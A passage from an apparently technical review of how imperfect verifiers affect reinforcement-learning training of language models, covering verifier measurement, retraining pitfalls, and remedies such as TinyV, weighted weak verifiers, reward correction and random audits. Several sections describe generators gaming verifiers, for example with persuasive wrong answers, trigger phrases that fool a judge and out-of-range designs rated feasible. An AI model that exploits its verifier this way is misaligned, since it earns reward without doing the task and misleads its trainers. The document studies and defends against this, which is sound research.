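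At that point, q is 0.96 and the measured AUC is 0.506, so A_own could be anything from 0 to 1 and the AUC gives no information about the verifier's own task. Before training, when q was 0.16 and the AUC was 0.92, A_own had to be at least 0.90.

AUC can even be higher for the worse of two verifiers. In an engine-design task, a perfect feasibility checker had an AUC of 0.515, while an imperfect one had 0.532 because its scores also contained a little information about the other requirement, the engine's mass.

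Retraining in response to such a measurement can damage a good verifier, which Cieślak and Łubiński call the *refresh trap*. In their test, a generator proposed programs for analysing heart signals, and a small verifier checked whether each program fit the device's time and memory limits. The verifier initially made this check with an AUC of 1.00 on the original generator's proposals. They then retrained it on the trained generator's proposals, with overall success as the label. Its AUC fell to about 0.9 for a small neural network and to between 0.5 and 0.6 for decision trees. When they used the retrained verifiers to help choose among 16 proposals, more of the chosen programs broke the limits.

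Training the verifier on correct labels for its own requirement helped but wasn't always enough. In one of four settings, the AUC still fell to 0.77 because the new proposals contained too few violations to learn from. Mixing in an equal number of the original generator's proposals kept the AUC at 1.00 in all four settings. Kirchner and colleagues and *DeepSeekMath* also kept training their verifiers on older examples.

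These verifiers were small classifiers, and nobody has yet measured the refresh trap with a language model as the verifier. A fall in AUC can also reflect a real failure of the verifier. In another engine-design experiment, a generator pushed its designs so far outside the normal range that the verifier rated them 99.99% likely to be feasible, when only 1.8% were. The AUC looks much the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the developer has to test the verifier on stored failures of the kind it should catch and, separately, on new answers that it accepts.

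### Symptoms, causes and tests

Several of these problems can occur together, so a positive result on one test does not rule out the others.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward rises, reference score stalls or falls | Exploitation, or a reference evaluator that is too strict | Plot the exploitation rate and the number of false credits; have people check a sample of the disagreements |
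| Reference score is flat | Verifier ceiling, or a generator that can't learn more from these problems | Repeat the run with known answers or a much better verifier as the reward |
| Reference score rises slowly | Random verifier errors, or problems that are too hard | Run the same control; if it learns faster, the verifier is slowing the generator |
| Reward is close to its maximum and learning has stopped | Verifier accepts nearly everything, or the problems have become too easy | Count the groups in which every answer gets the same reward, then check those answers with the reference evaluator |
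| Accuracy rises on sampled answers | Real improvement, or more consistent use of answers the generator already favoured | Compare random sampling with greedy decoding on the same held-out problems |
| Verifier's scores are far from the reference scores, but the gap is steady | Harmless shift, or errors in ranking | Compare how the two rank answers to the same problem |
| Rubric scores rise and answers get longer | More complete answers, or an incomplete rubric | Compare whole answers with the original generator's, without the rubric |
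| Verifier's AUC or J falls on the latest answers | Generator no longer makes the errors the verifier detects, or it has learned to fool the verifier | Test the verifier on stored failures of its own kind and on newly accepted answers |
| A retrained verifier misses errors that it used to catch | Too few such errors in the new training data, or labels for the wrong requirement | Retrain with old failures mixed in and labels for the verifier's own requirement, changing one at a time |

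## Getting further without a larger verifier

When a control run shows that the verifier is limiting what the generator learns, several cheaper changes are worth trying before a larger verifier. Spending more compute on sampling with the same verifier probably isn't one of them. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, generators of 0.5B and 1.5B parameters learned grade-school maths from verdicts with artificial errors, and sampling many more answers per problem did not close the accuracy gap that the errors caused.

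### Give the verifier the known answer

If the training problems have known answers, the verifier should have access to them, because this makes its task much easier. A program can compare most of the generator's answers with the known ones, leaving the verifier only the cases that the program gets wrong.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) first measured how often such a program errs by having two larger language models recheck 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of these answers to be correct, and a manual check of 200 of those found only one mistake. Most of the checker's errors came from differences in wording, formatting and notation. Early in training, the checker rejected every answer to about 50% of problems, but only 35% actually had no correct answer. The generator learns nothing from a problem when the checker rejects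 every answer to it.

TinyV is a 1.5B model that reads the problem, the known answer and the generator's final answer, and outputs only "True" or "False". It runs only when the checker rejects an answer, and an answer passes if either of them accepts it. Suppose the checker accepts a share T₁ of correct answers and F₁ of wrong ones, and the model accepts T₂ and F₂ of those that the checker rejected. Together they have

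TPR = T₁ + (1 − T₁)·T₂ and FPR = F₁ + (1 − F₁)·F₂

A checker that accepts 70% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones has a J of 0.69. Adding a model that rechecks the rejected answers, accepting 90% of the correct ones and 3% of the wrong ones, raises J to 0.93.

Xu and colleagues trained two 7B generators with and without TinyV:

| Test | General 7B, checker alone | General 7B, with TinyV | Maths 7B, checker alone | Maths 7B, with TinyV |
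|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

TinyV added only 6% to training time. A version that reasoned before its verdict did about equally well, but training took 54 hours instead of 19.

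The average gains are somewhat inflated because one of the four tests, HardVerify-Math, consists of 250 questions that the rule-based checker tends to get wrong, and the checker had the same trouble with the training problems. On the other three tests, the average gain was 0.2 points for the general model and 1.6 for the maths model. A developer whose answers are all plain numbers would probably gain little from the method.

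The remedy can also do harm, because the pair accepts every wrong answer that the small model accepts. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported. If the small model has a weakness, the generator can use it to get past a checker that was very hard to fool. Running the reference evaluator on a sample of the rescued answers throughout training would therefore be sensible. And if the answer key is wrong, comparing answers with it more accurately only enforces the error more reliably.

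### Combine several weak verifiers

When the correct answers aren't known, a developer can combine the outputs of several weak verifiers. Weaver, the method in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), weights the verifiers and then distils their combined output into one small model, which avoids running every verifier on every answer.

Weighting helps because equal votes ignore how accurate each verifier is. If the verifiers err independently, the best rule adds log(TPR/FPR) for each one that accepts and log((1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR)) for each one that rejects. A verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 then contributes +2.2 or −2.2, while one with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4 contributes only +0.4 or −0.4, so the first outweighs five of the second.

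It is even possible to estimate the weights without labels, from how often the verifiers agree. Let m be the share of answers on which two verifiers agree minus the share on which they disagree, and let a be twice a verifier's accuracy minus 1. If errors are independent and each verifier is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, m for two verifiers is the product of their a values. With three verifiers A, B and C, this gives

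a_A = √(m_AB · m_AC / m_BC)

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The three values of m are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so a_A is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time.

This calculation fails when verifiers share errors. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, B is right 70% of the time, and C is an exact copy of B. Because B and C always agree, the formula gives them accuracies of 100% and gives A only 66%, so the two worst verifiers get the largest weights. Real verifiers are not exact copies, but they can still share many errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges were worth about two independent votes. By the usual formula for n equally correlated votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the correlation ρ was about 0.44, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.3 votes. The paired small critics described earlier helped only after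 they had trained on different answers, and the same is probably true of verifiers.

In the curves fitted to Weaver's results, accuracy with 8B models on college-level questions levels off at about 84% as the number of samples grows, compared with 72% for majority voting. But for 99% of the questions, at least one sample would eventually be correct, so the combined verifiers fail to pick out many correct answers. On MMLU-Pro, another set of questions, the fitted limit was 69% for Weaver and 72% for an unweighted combination, so weighting isn't always an advantage. These limits are extrapolations, and differences of a few points between them mean little.

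These results are all about picking answers, and training a generator against the verifiers would push it toward the errors they share. Some evidence from training is encouraging, though. Gupta and Joshi cite a tool-based verifier for which only 25–39% of the answers it accepted were correct. Training that used its verdicts as weights in a majority vote still did better than plain voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the verdicts to discard answers outright made results worse.

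### Correct the reward for known error rates

If the verdicts can't be made more accurate, the trainer can adjust the reward for their known error rates. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, took this idea from work on learning with mislabelled data. The aim is an adjusted reward, a·r + b, that averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The verifier's reward r averages TPR on correct answers and FPR on wrong ones, so

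a·TPR + b = 1 and a·FPR + b = 0

Solving for a and b gives

adjusted reward = (r − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

The verifier in the first section's table accepts 90% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones, so an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.85/0.75 = 1.13 and a rejected one gets −0.15/0.75 = −0.20. A correct answer then averages 0.9 × 1.13 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.15 × 1.13 − 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.

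This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes b and dividing by the standard deviation removes a. If the verifier accepts three answers out of eight, the advantages are +1.29 for accepted answers and −0.77 for rejected ones, with or without the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the divisor with an estimate of what the standard deviation would be if every verdict were correct. In this group, the estimated share of correct answers is (0.375 − 0.15)/0.75 = 0.30, so the divisor is √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.46 and the advantages become +1.82 and −1.09.

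They also tested the correction in Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If all problems share one pair of error rates, the correction there simply multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference copy. Without the correction, that penalty holds back a generator trained with a noisy verifier.

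The results are positive but hard to interpret. With a reward model that accepted 2% of wrong maths answers and rejected 39% of correct ones, the correction raised a 1B generator's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2% and a 0.6B generator's from 70.9% to 73.2%. On code, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points. In a run with artificial noise, the corrected 1B generator reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% with perfect verdicts. Removing noise can't explain that difference, so the larger updates may have helped for some other reason.

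One of the controls also shows how much the runs vary. It corrected the reward but kept GRPO's usual division, so it should have matched the uncorrected run almost exactly. With one reward model, it scored 72.8% and the uncorrected run scored 76.5%. That 3.7-point difference is larger than the full correction's gains over uncorrected GRPO, which were 2.7 and 2.8 points.

Estimating the error rates requires labelled answers. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training problems for this. They made the wrong answers by altering correct ones, and these may be easier to catch than the generator's own mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses checkers that reject correct answers, such as 12/36 when the key has 1/3. According to Gupta and Joshi, one of the paper's corrections needs only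 the false-negative rate, which a small verifier estimates during training by rechecking about 10% of the rejections. With real verifiers, the paper's corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward.

When J is small, the correction amplifies random noise in the rewards. If the verifier accepts correct answers at a rate of 0.6 and incorrect ones at 0.4, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of +3 and a rejected one gets −2, although the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

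More fundamentally, the correction gives every accepted answer the same reward, so it can't help with errors that depend on the answer. In the earlier example, the verifier accepted persuasive wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones. After the correction, correct answers get an average reward of 1.00 and persuasive wrong ones get 1.06, so the generator still gets the most reward by being persuasive. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues' correction also failed on answer keys filled with the model's own wrong answers, even when it used the true error rates. Nobody has tested either method against errors that the generator can learn to trigger.

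### Send doubtful answers to a larger verifier

A larger verifier adds much less compute if it scores only some of the answers. In the earlier budget for a 32B generator, a frozen 1.5B scalar verifier added 1.2% to the generator's compute and a 32B one added 25%. If the small verifier scores every answer and the 32B one rescores only the 10% with the least certain scores, together they add 1.2% + 2.5% = 3.7%. If the 32B verifier writes out its reasoning, they add 13.7%, which is less than half of what an 8B verifier adds when it writes out its reasoning for every answer.

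*Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with a fixed budget for calls to a second verifier. If the confidence score is high, the trainer uses the small verifier's verdict. If the score is in a middle range, the trainer also runs the second verifier and uses the verdict only if the two agree. It leaves all other answers out of the update. With a 0.8B generator on grade-school maths, this raised verifier costs by 16%. About 7.0% of the updates it kept pushed the generator in the wrong direction, compared with 9.6% for a random selection of the same size. But it kept only 41% of all updates, so more than half of the generator's answers went unused.

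Such a system fails when the small verifier gives a persuasive wrong answer a high probability of being correct, because that answer is never passed to the larger verifier. The developer should therefore also send a random sample of accepted answers for checking.

Moya and colleagues tested random checks on the digit-replacement task from the previous section, where ordinary training ended with 2.2% correct answers. Their method uses the wrong answers that the checks uncover to adjust each update:

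1. Find the parameter change that would make these wrong answers less likely.
2. Remove the part of that change that would affect how fast the verifier's acceptance rate rises.
3. Add what remains to the normal update.

Assuming the verifier never rejects a correct answer, correct answers must become more common if acceptance rises as before while accepted wrong answers become rarer. Checking all accepted answers led to 97.2% correct answers, and checking a random quarter led to 95.2%. Using a 32B scalar verifier to check a quarter would add at most about 6% to the generator's compute. But this task was an easy case, because it had one kind of exploit, which the generator already used often before reinforcement learning, and the checks were always right, unlike a larger verifier's.

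Occasional training on better verdicts seems less effective than reducing the errors directly. Gupta and Joshi describe runs by Egashira and colleagues in which a perfect verifier replaced the faulty one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier every tenth step was enough to make a lasting plateau temporary. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the generator kept producing the trigger, presumably because the faulty verifier rewarded it again in between.

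The errors found this way can also go into the small verifier's training data, along with its old failures. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, training a judge on phrases that fooled it cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A new search still found phrases that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### Use the verifier's comments and reward only correct answers

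If the verifier's output sets the reward, the generator can earn reward for errors the verifier misses. A developer who has known answers can avoid this by rewarding only correct final answers and treating the verifier's output as advice.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, run the generator and verifier in a loop. The generator writes a solution, and the verifier either accepts it or rejects it with a comment. The generator then revises any rejected solution, and the verifier reads it again. This repeats until the verifier accepts a solution or the loop reaches the maximum number of rounds.

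Useful comments are difficult to train, because a known final answer reveals that a solution is wrong but not where it went wrong. Wu and Raghunathan rely on the fact that a model finds errors more easily when it can compare the attempt with a reference solution:

1. The generator attempts a problem.
2. The verifier, which doesn't see the reference solution, writes a verdict and a comment.
3. The same model, now with the reference solution in its prompt, acts as the teacher. It gives its own probabilities for each token of a comment on the same attempt.
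4. Training moves the verifier's probabilities towards the teacher's. A separate reward encourages correct verdicts.

The verifier has to train on text it writes itself. Training it on comments written by the teacher didn't improve results. Rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only slightly. In one test problem, each term of a sequence after the first 2,020 is the average of the previous 2,020, and the question asks for the limit, rounded down. The generator averaged the first 2,020 terms and answered 1010 instead of 1347. The untrained verifier accepted this answer, but the verifier trained with the full method rejected it and identified the faulty assumption.

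Wu and Raghunathan compared three verifier sizes with a frozen 8B generator, on maths problems that it solved less than 20% of the time unaided. After up to 20 rounds, the accuracies were:

| Verifier | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | No better than the untrained 8B | 21.7% |
| 4B | No better than the untrained 8B | 26.4% |
| 8B | 20.6% | 27.4% |

After training, the 4B and 8B verifiers differed by one point, which means little on about 150 problems, so the 4B verifier was practically as good. The 1.7B verifier was clearly worse, though training brought it level with an untrained model almost five times its size. For comparison, a 32B generator without a verifier solved 17.8%.

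In this comparison the generator used the advice but did not learn from it. Wu and Raghunathan then took an 8B generator that had stopped improving under ordinary training on known answers and continued training it in the loop with a frozen, trained verifier. The reward depended only on whether the final revision matched the known answer. The generator's first-attempt accuracy without a verifier rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. On problems that the original model had never solved in 32 attempts, it rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. The same number of extra steps of ordinary training brought no improvement.

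Most of this gain did not depend on the trained verifier. When the generator commented on its own solutions, first-attempt accuracy across both groups of problems rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained verifier. Practice in revising apparently contributed more than the quality of the comments. The trained verifier made a larger difference when the loop also ran at use time (43.3% against 39.4% after 20 rounds). Nobody has varied the verifier's size in this kind of training, but a small trained verifier may well be enough, since an untrained one gives about 80% of the gain in first-attempt accuracy.

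The verifier's mistakes matter less here because none of them leads to reward for a wrong answer. If the verifier accepts a wrong solution, the loop ends and the generator gets no reward. If it rejects a correct one, the generator may revise it into a wrong one, but it can also learn to ignore bad advice. Poor comments waste compute and slow learning. The generator can still be rewarded for reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning, as in ordinary training on known answers.

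The method needs a final answer that a program can check for every problem the generator trains on, and reference solutions for training the verifier. Neither is needed after training, and the version in which the generator comments on its own work needs only the final answers. Essays, advice and open research questions have no such answer, so the reward still has to come from the verifier's judgment.
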